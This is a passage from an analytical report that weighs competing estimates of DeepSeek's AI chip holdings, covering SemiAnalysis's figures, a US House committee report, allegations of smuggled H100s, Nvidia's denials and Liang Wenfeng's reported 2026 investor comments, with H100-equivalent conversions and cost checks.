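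Amodei made the same argument from experience. He wrote that DeepSeek and the American companies have many more chips than they use for their best-known models. They use the rest for research, for larger models that are not ready, and for training runs that need more than one attempt. Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its main model at the time. SemiAnalysis pointed out that Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions from Google and Amazon if that had been its only cost.

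Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, agreed that the price of the final training run is a poor guide to a model's full cost. CSIS quoted him with approval but added that DeepSeek had not deceived anyone, since it had stated clearly what the $5.6 million left out.

A laboratory that produced V2, V3 and R1 within nine months almost certainly needed more than the 2,048 chips it used for V3. But that is as good a reason to believe it had 15,000 chips as 50,000, and High-Flyer's A100s already provided a large reserve for experiments.

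Amodei guessed that 50,000 Hopper chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. That would be a believable scale for a laboratory whose models were less than a year behind theirs. The comparison makes the number plausible but does not independently support it, because Amodei took the 50,000 from SemiAnalysis and used it to argue that DeepSeek was not especially short of hardware.

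The job adverts are more direct evidence, since they come from DeepSeek. According to SemiAnalysis, some advertised access to tens of thousands of GPUs without limits on use. If that is literally true, DeepSeek had at least 20,000 chips, well above the 12,200 in its technical disclosures. But recruiters have a reason to round up, and a company with 10,000 A100s and a few thousand H800s might well make the same claim. The adverts also do not help with the legal question, because SemiAnalysis does not report that they named any chip.

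The largest part of the estimate, 30,000 H20s, is easy to believe. Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in nine months, by SemiAnalysis's count, so DeepSeek's share would have been about 3%. DeepSeek could buy them legally, and their fast memory suited a company with a suddenly popular chatbot. H20s also make up most of the roughly 48,000 chips in the estimate that DeepSeek has not described. The rest are 10,000 H100s and nearly 8,000 H800s.

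In early 2025, The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* doubted that DeepSeek could have trained V3 from scratch on only 2,048 chips, and would not accept the claim until someone else had repeated the work. Most of the reason for doubt has since gone, because the reported GPU-hours are about what a model of V3's size should need under the standard formula for training computation.

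DeepSeek had published no computing figures for R1, and Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that it had left them out because they would have revealed more chips than its public account suggested. When DeepSeek published the figures in September 2025, they came to only about 5% of V3's GPU-hours, in line with Amodei's guess in January that R1 had probably been very cheap to produce once V3 existed.

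### Doubts about the number

Thompson argued in Stratechery that V3's design suggests DeepSeek used H800s. On each chip, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units to manage communication with other chips. Nvidia's usual programming tools did not allow this, so its engineers had to write instructions in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips. In his view, this effort made sense only if the links between the chips were slow, and a company with plenty of H100s would have built a larger cluster instead. Thompson thought it likely that DeepSeek had used legal chips.

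This is a good reason to believe DeepSeek about V3, but it is weaker as an objection to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s, nearly five times as many as V3 required, so DeepSeek could have trained the model as it described and still had H100s elsewhere. CSIS accepted Thompson's evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s but noted that this did not show it used only H800s. As CSIS also pointed out, DeepSeek would have a strong reason to hide any H100s, because admitting to them would mean confessing to a breach of US law. But its silence about H100s isn't evidence either way, since an honest company that had none would also have said nothing about them.

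The most direct challenge to Wang's figure of 50,000 came from China. On 26 January 2025 the investment firm Shixiang held a private discussion of DeepSeek with dozens of AI researchers and investors, and ChinaTalk published a translation of the summary two days later. The participants rejected Wang's figure and estimated that DeepSeek had 10,000 old A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s from before the ban. They also said that the company took compliance seriously and had bought no chips in breach of the rules. A second translation, Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, has the same figures.

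The participants' estimate of 3,000 H800s fits well with the 2,224 that DeepSeek reported using to serve its models a month later. But they said they were relying on public information, so they were mostly repeating what DeepSeek and High-Flyer had already disclosed. The summary does not name the person who made the claim about compliance or explain how that person knew. It also leaves out H20s, which DeepSeek could have bought legally at the time, so the participants may have undercounted DeepSeek's chips even if they were right that all of them were lawful.

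Neither these critics nor the people who repeated SemiAnalysis's count had access to the evidence behind it. One chart in the free part of the report credits Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, alongside the firm, but this doesn't show that he confirmed the count. That chart accompanies the statement about spending, and the chart after the breakdown of chips credits only SemiAnalysis.

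DeepSeek's service problems in early 2025 are a further reason to doubt that all 50,000 chips were in place. When millions of people tried its chatbot after the release of R1, the service suffered widespread outages and DeepSeek stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it far more likely that DeepSeek lacked computing power and reopened registration after buying or renting more. A company with 30,000 H20s installed would have been well equipped for such a surge, so the shortage fits better with many of those chips still being on order.

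## The US government's case: the congressional report and the H100 allegation

In April 2025 a US House committee said DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips and suggested that it had acquired them illegally. The committee took its count from SemiAnalysis, so it does not independently support that firm's estimate. In June a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, the Hopper chip that Chinese companies have never been able to buy without a licence. The official may have relied on separate intelligence, but disclosed none of it.

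### The committee's 60,000 chips

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report, on 16 April 2025. The committee can investigate and recommend laws, but it does not enforce export controls, and its conclusions have no legal force. Most of the report concerns issues other than chips. It alleges that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors its answers, and trained its models on the output of American ones (distillation).

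The House Select Committee on the CCP cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of at least 60,000 chips, made up of 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. The endnotes for the total and the breakdown both lead to *DeepSeek Debates*, the report Patel and colleagues had published in January. The committee's total is therefore the analysts' 50,000 Hopper chips plus High-Flyer's A100s, not a separate estimate.

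The committee had a second source for the A100s. In its pages on DeepSeek's ownership, it cited the paper in which DeepSeek's own staff described High-Flyer's 10,000-chip machine. So one-sixth of the total chip count has independent support, but High-Flyer bought those chips legally in 2021.

The committee also made the estimate sound firmer, writing of "at least" 60,000 chips in all where SemiAnalysis had written of "around" 50,000 Hopper chips. It listed all 30,000 H20s among the chips DeepSeek probably had access to already, and counted further orders separately. The free part of SemiAnalysis's report leaves unclear whether DeepSeek already had access to all of those H20s. The committee may have seen the paid part, but it gave no other source.

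The committee gathered its own evidence for its findings on ownership and distillation, including Chinese corporate filings and a written statement from OpenAI. It cited nothing comparable on chips. All 13 endnotes in the part of the report on chips refer to published material, mostly news articles.

### The accusation of smuggling

The House Select Committee on the CCP worded its main finding on chips cautiously, writing that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" Nvidia's chips and "reportedly utilizes" tens of thousands that are "currently restricted from export" to China. Later in the report, it made the stronger claim that there was "growing evidence of a coordinated effort" by DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to import banned chips illegally.

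The words "currently restricted" make the legal case sound stronger than it is. When the report came out, all 60,000 chips on the list would have needed a licence, but the H20 had needed one for only a week. The committee's recommendations still called for extending the controls to the H20, so the committee probably wrote the passage before the rule changed and counted only the other 30,000 chips. Of those, only the 10,000 H100s had required a licence from the start.

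The committee supported its claim of a coordinated effort with Nvidia's large sales through Singapore, a criminal case there, a *Wall Street Journal* report on Chinese buyers evading the controls, and a Commerce Department inquiry into whether DeepSeek had imported restricted chips. The sales figures and the newspaper report concern Chinese buyers in general, and an open inquiry does not establish that DeepSeek imported the chips. The criminal case has the closest link to DeepSeek, but the committee overstated it. It wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports to DeepSeek, while the Reuters headline in its endnote describes a fraud case that the media had linked to Nvidia chips.

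Part of the committee's complaint concerns lawful trade. The committee criticised Nvidia for designing chips that were as powerful as the rules allowed, and acknowledged that this had made it possible to export them to China. That is a reasonable argument for stricter rules, but it does little to support the smuggling charge, because DeepSeek would have needed fewer H100s if it relied more on H800s and H20s.

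### How the claim grew

*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), a press release from the majority on the House Select Committee on the CCP, listed the chips under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement", but the text below it was more tentative. The committee cited reports that DeepSeek was "developed using" more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, and added that these "may have been" acquired by evading the controls. It did not say how many of the 60,000 this might apply to.

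The release also changed what the number measures. SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips DeepSeek could use for all its work, including High-Flyer's trading, but the release's phrase "developed using" suggests that DeepSeek needed all 60,000 to build its model. Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* went further, attributing to SemiAnalysis the claim that DeepSeek had trained its models on at least 60,000 chips.

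The Democrats' version, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), kept the sentence about 60,000 chips but dropped an item headed "Corporate Complicity", which accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of having the company design a chip to exploit loopholes. Both parties said that DeepSeek might have evaded the controls, but only the Republicans made Nvidia's conduct a headline finding.

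Three months later the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, overstated the report's findings. In a letter opposing new H20 sales, he told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the report had "detailed" how H20s "directly enabled" the development of R1 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The report lists H20s among DeepSeek's chips but does not connect them with R1. In its account of R1 that September, DeepSeek named only H800s and A100s. It could still have used H20s for other research, but the committee had shown no evidence of that.

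### What the committee asked Nvidia for

On the day they released the report, Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Nvidia asking for its sales records. They argued that DeepSeek's ability to build advanced models "suggests that loopholes or indirect channels may still exist", according to ML Strategies' *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), a law-firm summary. This inference is weak because DeepSeek could have trained V3 on a modest number of lawfully bought H800s.

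The lawmakers asked Nvidia for a list of every customer in China or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) that had bought more than 499 AI chips since the start of 2020. According to Tom's Hardware, the list was to include each customer's name, the types and quantities of chips, the dates, and the stated final destination. The lawmakers also asked for all communications between Nvidia and DeepSeek, and for any contracts with Chinese organisations under US restrictions. Claims Journal (2025), which carried Bloomberg's account, reported that the request covered 11 countries, presumably China and the ten ASEAN members at the time, and that the deadline was 30 April.

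A complete list would have been very useful for confirming lawful purchases. It could have shown whether DeepSeek or High-Flyer bought about 10,000 H800s, and whether the chips arrived before October 2023. It would have been less useful for exposing smugglers, who give false destinations and can split their orders. A network would have needed 21 buyers to gather 10,000 H100s without any of them buying more than 499.

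Nvidia replied publicly that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that officials would tell the company if they wanted something different. It also said that Singapore was often only the billing address for goods that went elsewhere, though not to China. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

### The State Department official

The H100 allegation became official in June 2025, when a senior State Department official made it anonymously in a Reuters interview. It appears in full in NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. Most of the interview concerned DeepSeek's alleged help for China's military and intelligence services. On chips, the official claimed that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls", and was trying to access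 data centres in the region to use American chips remotely.

A shell company has little or no business of its own, so it can hide the real buyer. For example, one in Malaysia could order servers as if for its own use, then send them to China. If DeepSeek secretly owned the company, the purchase could break the 2023 US rules even if the servers stayed in Malaysia, because those rules also cover Chinese-owned companies abroad.

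According to the same Reuters story, however, Chinese companies could at the time legally use H100s remotely, in data centres in unrestricted countries. The exceptions were companies on a US trade blacklist and cases in which the exporter knew that the chips would help to develop weapons of mass destruction. The United States had not put DeepSeek on any blacklist. The official's third claim may therefore have described a lawful plan, even though it came in the same sentence as an allegation of evasion.

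The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls, and gave no further details of the shell companies. That refusal is hard to reconcile with the claim about "large volumes", because if DeepSeek had thousands of H100s in China, somebody had already evaded the controls. The official may have known more and been unable to reveal it. Or DeepSeek may have been renting the H100s abroad, which could have given it access to large volumes without any smuggling. "Large volumes" is also vague, and could mean 2,000 chips or 20,000.

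Three other sources, whom Reuters described as familiar with the matter, told the agency that DeepSeek had H100s it had procured after the US ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that Alexandr Wang had alleged in January. Reuters could not verify the number. These sources made a stronger legal claim than the official did, because chips that a company procures are normally its own, but Reuters did not report where DeepSeek kept the chips or who sold them.

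Nvidia answered that its review "indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". It added that it did not support parties that had violated US export controls. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its chips or the shell companies. The shorter version in the Taipei Times includes the official's claim but omits the three sources and Nvidia's denial about H100s.

### Nvidia's records

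The committee obtained documents from Nvidia, which Moolenaar described in a letter to Lutnick on 28 January 2026. The documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026). The full letter describes "extensive technical support" from Nvidia that helped DeepSeek train efficiently on H800s (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Nvidia also proposed packaging DeepSeek's models for its own business customers.

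Moolenaar objected that Nvidia's help had let DeepSeek get near-leading results from a weaker chip, which undermined the purpose of the controls, and that China's military had later adopted the models. He did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law by helping DeepSeek. He wrote that the company "was not on any U.S. blacklist" at the time, that nothing in the public record marked it as a military contractor, and that Nvidia had treated it as a legitimate customer entitled to standard support. He used the episode to argue for strict enforcement of the new rule on H200 sales.

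The letter does not identify any sale of H100s to DeepSeek or give a count of its chips. The only chip it links to DeepSeek's training is the H800. Moolenaar repeated that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China", citing the committee's April 2025 report, which had relied on SemiAnalysis. Nine months after that report, and with a set of internal documents, the committee still relied on SemiAnalysis's estimate for its published case on the number of chips.

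Moolenaar quoted an internal Nvidia report to show how much Nvidia had helped DeepSeek, but whoever wrote it was apparently copying from DeepSeek's own V3 report. The quoted sentence, which puts V3's full training at only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, appears word for word in DeepSeek's report. So does the phrase about an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which Moolenaar used to describe what Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek to achieve. A year earlier, in a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP, he had warned Americans to be sceptical of DeepSeek's self-reported costs. The quotation does not show that Nvidia measured the GPU-hours itself, and it gives no detail of what Nvidia's engineers did.

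Nvidia's staff worked with DeepSeek in 2024, so Nvidia had some first-hand knowledge as well as its sales records when it said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had used H800s. This makes its denial more credible for the models on which the two companies worked together. The denial is weaker evidence about the rest of DeepSeek's hardware, since a company with smuggled H100s would have had good reason to hide them from Nvidia's engineers.

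In its press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP again went further than the letter it was summarising. It wrote that DeepSeek had used Nvidia products that China's military "then procured". The letter describes the military using DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, not its chips. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces and that it would make no sense for them to depend on American technology. In The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Chinese embassy spokesperson objected to politicising trade but did not discuss DeepSeek's hardware. DeepSeek did not respond.

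### Does DeepSeek have H100s?

The claim that DeepSeek has H100s rests on SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 10,000 and the accounts of the State Department official and the three other people who spoke to Reuters. The committee and the press mostly repeated SemiAnalysis's estimate. The German technology site heise, reporting that estimate, added that the H100s came from the grey market, meaning unofficial resellers, but named no seller or route.

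The three Reuters sources provide the best evidence for the charge. They described chips that DeepSeek had procured, and they rejected the highest figure in circulation, 50,000 H100s, which people passing on a rumour would have been less likely to do. Their account also fits SemiAnalysis's much lower estimate of 10,000 H100s. But SemiAnalysis had published that estimate five months earlier, and Reuters did not explain how the sources knew what they did. They could have been drawing on the same industry contacts as the analysts, or on the published estimate itself.

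Nvidia's denial covers only the chips DeepSeek had used, apparently for its known models, and not all the chips it owned or could rent. As with its earlier statements about DeepSeek, Nvidia had a commercial interest in the answer and would not normally know if a smuggler resold its chips. DeepSeek has not publicly answered the H100 allegation.

DeepSeek probably had access to some H100s by mid-2025. Several people in different positions said so, the chips were available to rent abroad, and the company had the money and the motive. The figure of 10,000 has much less support, as it comes from one firm that has not published its method. The charge that DeepSeek illegally obtained H100s in China is plausible but unproven, because none of the public accounts identifies a shipment, a seller or a data centre.

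US officials have not supplied the missing information since. According to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a senior Trump administration official made a separate allegation about Blackwell chips in February 2026 but declined to say how DeepSeek had obtained them. The next day, a congressman raised that report at a House hearing with David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement. According to Reuters' *China has not yet received any Nvidia H200 chips, US official says*, Peters confirmed that "there is chip smuggling" and called it one of his top priorities, but the article does not report him confirming anything about DeepSeek.

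A record tying particular chips to DeepSeek could settle the matter. Nvidia's hardware carries serial numbers, so an investigator who obtained one from a DeepSeek data centre in China could trace the chip to its first buyer, see what destination that buyer had declared, and check whether BIS had issued a licence. The investigator would also need an invoice, a bank transfer or messages linking DeepSeek to the seller to show that it had arranged the purchase itself. Without that evidence, DeepSeek might have bought the chips inside China from a dealer who had smuggled them earlier. That could still be a violation, but it would not match the official's account of shell companies. A rental contract for H100s in Malaysia would explain DeepSeek's access without any smuggling.

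The committee seems to have recognised that such records were missing. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on the CCP recommended that chipmakers track the final users of their products, that BIS require some exported chips to be able to verify their location, and that whistleblowers receive a share of any penalties. These measures would help most with future shipments, because an H100 that reached China in 2023 has no such tracking, although an insider could still report it.

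In a letter dated 11 November 2026, lawmakers asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve all records on exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China or to anyone who might divert them there (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They were responding to reports about another company, the Singapore-based Megaspeed, but their request is broad enough to cover whatever the State Department official had seen about DeepSeek's H100s before speaking to Reuters. The next day, Moolenaar and two other House chairmen asked for the second time that Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive, appear before Congress, together with Nvidia's general counsel and the Commerce official in charge of export controls (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang*, 2026).

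## How many chips: testing the totals

The 60,000 chips that SemiAnalysis and the House committee attributed to DeepSeek would have the computing speed of about 28,000 H100s. The chips that DeepSeek itself had disclosed by early 2025 would match about 5,400 H100s. In May 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips and had received most of them very recently. If that is accurate, the large estimates from early 2025 were probably too high.

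### The figures side by side

Two of the figures in the table below are new. Liang's comes from a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 published as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026). The other comes from The Information, a technology news site, which claimed that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg summarised the claim in *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), and PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) puts the number of chips at 2,000 to 2,300.

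| Source and date | Chips | What the count means | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer and DeepSeek, 2021–24 | 10,000 A100s | Holdings | 3,200 | Company paper, interviews |
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | Use (training V3) | 2,048 | Company paper |
| Alexandr Wang, January 2025 | 50,000 H100s | Holdings | 50,000 | No evidence given |
| Shixiang discussion, January 2025 | 10,000 A100s, possibly 3,000 H800s | Holdings | 6,200 | Public information |
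| Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | 50,000 Hopper chips, 10,000 A100s | Access | 27,700 | Unpublished method |
| DeepSeek, early 2025 | 2,224 H800s | Use (serving users) | 2,224 | Company post |
| House committee, April 2025 | 60,000 of four types | Access | 27,700 | SemiAnalysis |
| State Department official, June 2025 | "Large volumes" of H100s | Access | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| The Information, December 2025 | 2,000–2,300 Blackwell chips | Use | 4,600–5,200 if all B200s | Unnamed sources |
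| Liang Wenfeng, May 2026 | Mix not given | Probably holdings | 20,000 | Leaked transcript |

Only SemiAnalysis and Liang give totals for DeepSeek's whole fleet that go well beyond what the company had already published. The committee copied SemiAnalysis's figure, and Wang probably misquoted it.

### Converting the 60,000

The conversion divides each chip's dense 16-bit speed by the H100's 989 teraFLOPS and multiplies the result by the number of chips:

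- A100s: 10,000 × 312 ÷ 989 ≈ 3,200
- H800s: 10,000 × 989 ÷ 989 = 10,000
- H100s: 10,000 × 989 ÷ 989 = 10,000
- H20s: 30,000 × 148 ÷ 989 ≈ 4,500

The total is about 27,700. H20s make up half the chips but only 16% of the computing speed, while H100s make up a sixth of the chips and 36% of the speed. The number of H100s therefore matters more for training than the number of H20s.

When the chips run trained models, however, memory bandwidth often limits their speed. An H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second from memory and an H100 reads 3.35. By this measure, an H20 is equivalent to about 1.2 H100s, and an A100 of the type High-Flyer bought is equivalent to about half an H100.

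| Fleet | Number of chips | H100-equivalents by computing speed | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 60,000 | 27,700 | 60,600 |
| Without the H100s | 50,000 | 17,700 | 50,600 |
| Without the H20s | 30,000 | 23,200 | 24,800 |
| Without either | 20,000 | 13,200 | 14,800 |

Without the H20s, the fleet would lose a sixth of its value for training but well over half of its value for generating text. The last column is an upper limit because a chip also has to process the user's prompt, which depends more on computing speed.

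Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has built an index to deal with this problem. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent with a long record of earlier text. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index accounts for memory size, memory bandwidth and links between chips as well as speed. By this measure, one GB300, a later Blackwell chip, equals eight H200s, a much bigger lead than it has in peak 8-bit speed. The index is still only a guide, because when Epoch AI checked it on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half of the calculated output.

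### What DeepSeek's known work rules out

DeepSeek's disclosures imply that it had at least about 5,400 H100-equivalents in February 2025. The fleet must have grown by the time DeepSeek trained V4, but training V4 required far fewer than 28,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimated 9.8 million GPU-hours of pretraining would take about 100 days on 4,000 H800s.

The H20s are the easiest part of the large estimate to doubt. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the H20, which has more and faster memory than an H100, had helped DeepSeek run its models more efficiently. A month later, DeepSeek reported that it ran all of its V3 and R1 services on H800s. If it had 30,000 H20s, it would probably have used some of them for those services. DeepSeek may have had some H20s for other purposes, but most of the 30,000 had probably not arrived.

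DeepSeek moved servers between research and serving users every day, which also suggests a smaller fleet. With 20,000 H100s and H800s, it could have met the peak user demand of 2,224 chips with 11% of them and left the researchers' machines alone. The schedule does not rule out a fleet that large, since reassigning idle servers saves money at any scale, but a company short of chips had more reason to do it.

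Another way to test the totals is to calculate how much computing each would leave for experiments. Laboratories seldom publish how they divide their computing between experiments and final training runs, so there is no reliable ratio to apply to DeepSeek. Instead, one can start with each estimated total and work out the ratio it implies.

Over a year, 27,700 H100-equivalents provide about 243 million chip-hours. Serving users at the February 2025 rate would take 16 million, and the reported training of V3 and R1 took 3 million. That leaves 224 million, or about 76 times the training total. The disclosed fleet of 5,400 would leave about ten times the training total. It is easy to believe that a research laboratory would use ten chip-hours on experiments and other work for each chip-hour of final training, but harder to explain 76.

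That comparison assumes that every chip is always busy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a central assumption that only 20% of China's installed chips are working at any moment. At that rate, the large fleet would also leave about ten hours for each hour of final training. DeepSeek probably kept its chips much busier than the national average, given how much effort it put into using them efficiently. The test makes the large fleet less likely but cannot exclude it.

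### Could High-Flyer have paid $1.6 billion?

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. Epoch AI has collected reported prices for the four chips, which allow a separate check. The table combines Epoch's price ranges with the chip counts in the SemiAnalysis breakdown.

| Chip | Number | Price per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | $10,000–15,000 | $100–150 million |
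| H800 | 10,000 | $25,000–35,000 | $250–350 million |
| H100 | 10,000 | $25,000–35,000 | $250–350 million |
| H20 | 30,000 | $10,000–15,000 | $300–450 million |
| **All chips** | **60,000** | | **$0.9–1.3 billion** |

Epoch AI cites one estimate that a complete eight-chip H100 server sells for about 38% more than its GPUs alone. Adding 38% to the price of the whole fleet gives $1.2–1.8 billion, so $1.6 billion is a reasonable price for the chips SemiAnalysis listed. This calculation checks only the firm's prices and doesn't support its chip count. Smuggled H100s might also have cost more than the table assumes.

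High-Flyer's ability to pay is harder to judge. A hedge fund can spend its fees and its own capital, but not its clients' money. The 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) High-Flyer spent on the A100 cluster is less than a tenth of the servers' estimated cost of $1.6 billion. The best evidence of greater wealth came later, in 2026, when DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first round of outside investment, according to *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026). Liang personally put in about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion), according to the same source, which is nearly twice the estimated cost of the servers.

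Liang may have earned some of that money after January 2025, so it does not prove that he could have spent $1.6 billion by then. But the sum makes it hard to argue that he could not afford the large fleet. He also did not need the full amount at once, because he bought the A100s in 2021 and may not yet have paid for all the H20s. His wealth is therefore consistent with either a large fleet or a small one.

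### Liang's figure for 2026

Liang reportedly gave investors the 20,000 figure while explaining why Chinese laboratories trailed American ones. He put DeepSeek's computing power an order of magnitude below that of the leading US companies, and said the shortage limited the size of its models and the number of experiments it could run. DeepSeek was buying every chip it could find at a reasonable price, according to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*.

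虎嗅网 warned that speech-recognition software had produced the transcript, that an AI system had then tidied it up, and that names and numbers might be wrong. The site had not heard the recording. DeepSeek has not confirmed the text, but 李 and 温 (2026) reported in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that investors in the company had told a Chinese newspaper it was genuine. Beliūnas found another reason to trust it. Liang described prices that recover the cost of equipment in ten months, for about a sixfold return, which is close to the theoretical profit margin of 545% that DeepSeek published in 2025.

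Many outlets have repeated the 20,000 figure, but they all depend on this one transcript. Some have also changed its meaning. Beliūnas, for example, refers to a "20,000-GPU fleet", although Liang was using a unit of computing power. The number of chips could be much higher if many of them are slower than an H100.

The timing of the deliveries is more revealing than the total. Naslovi.net's *DeepSeek: 1 NVIDIA GB300 GPU = 4 Huawei Ascend 950 GPUs* (2026) reports that most of the 20,000 H100-equivalents had arrived within the previous month or two, while Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports only "much of that capacity". If "most" is right, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents in the early spring of 2026. By contrast, SemiAnalysis had estimated more than a year earlier that DeepSeek had 20,000 H100s and H800s, excluding H20s and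 A100s.

Those two figures are difficult to reconcile. Data-centre chips normally last several years, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have worn out thousands of H100s in that time. Undelivered H20s can't explain the difference either, because the H100s and H800s alone exceed Liang's figure. However, SemiAnalysis counted chips that High-Flyer shared with DeepSeek, and Liang may have left out those the fund kept for trading. DeepSeek could also have rented some chips in early 2025 and given them up later.

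Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek had built all of its clusters itself, according to 李 and 温, which makes the rental explanation less likely. He was answering a question about plans for large clusters, so he may not have been thinking of short-term rentals. But if he meant it literally, his figure of 20,000 refers to chips DeepSeek owns, and the H100s that US officials described in 2025 were probably not rented either.

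Liang had reason to understate the number of chips, because a shortage helped explain why DeepSeek needed money, but also to overstate it, because a large fleet would have impressed investors. A serious misstatement would have been risky, since investors putting in billions could ask to see the equipment or the accounts. He had less reason to discuss where the chips came from. A total in H-equivalents can include smuggled chips without identifying them, so it does not help settle whether DeepSeek broke the law.

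Liang's comments on revenue offer a rough check. He suggested that business customers might bring in several hundred million dollars in 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. If sales were $300 million that year and covered the cost of the equipment in ten months, DeepSeek would need about $250 million of equipment to serve those customers. At $35,000 for an H100 and its share of a server, that would buy about 7,000 H100s, leaving the other 13,000 H100-equivalents for research and the free chatbot. The two claims are compatible, though they come from the same transcript and may share its errors.

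DeepSeek probably had between 5,400 and 10,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 and about 20,000 in May 2026. DeepSeek's technical disclosures strongly support the lower limit of the 2025 range. The upper limit depends on one remark in an unconfirmed transcript, so a fleet as large as SemiAnalysis described remains possible.

ChinaTalk's national estimates can't narrow the range for DeepSeek. Two of its writers separately estimated China's total, one by counting chips and the other by counting the work chips do. They got about 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Even the fleet SemiAnalysis attributes to DeepSeek would be only 1% of either total. In the work-based estimate, changing the assumed share of busy chips by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 (ChinaTalk), nearly seven times the SemiAnalysis fleet.

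### DeepSeek's Huawei chips

Some of DeepSeek's recent growth came from Huawei's Ascend processors. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had obtained 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell (B-series) chips. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸國產AI晶片落後美兩年 DeepSeek梁文鋒：卡在產能不夠*, he said this was too few to train DeepSeek's next model but enough to help Huawei get its software working.

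At 2.3 H100s per B200, 4,000 Blackwell chips equal about 9,000 H100s. Huawei's specifications give a similar result. The 950DT, one version of Huawei's chip, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. An H100 performs nearly twice as many, so 16,000 of the Huawei chips would equal about 8,000 H100s. But OKDIARIO notes that Liang did not identify the version he had received or say whether his four-to-one ratio applied to training or to serving users.

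It is also unclear whether Liang included these chips in his 20,000. If he did, they made up 40–45% of the total and would account for much of the recent increase. DeepSeek would then have had only 11,000–12,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips, even in May 2026. If he left them out, nearly all of the 20,000 could be Nvidia hardware, and the recent deliveries would need another explanation.

DeepSeek's next purchase would be far larger. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. 联合早报 published a Chinese version of the report, *DeepSeek据报在内蒙古数据中心部署16万片华为晶片*. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. According to a Ukrainian translation, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions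 and Huawei had no immediate comment.

By 8-bit speed, 160,000 of these chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, four times the computing power Liang described in May, while by memory bandwidth they would equal about 190,000 H100s. Bandwidth may be the more relevant measure, because DeepSeek intended to use the chips to run its models and was not planning to train on them. It had tried training earlier models on Huawei hardware but still relied on Nvidia chips for training.

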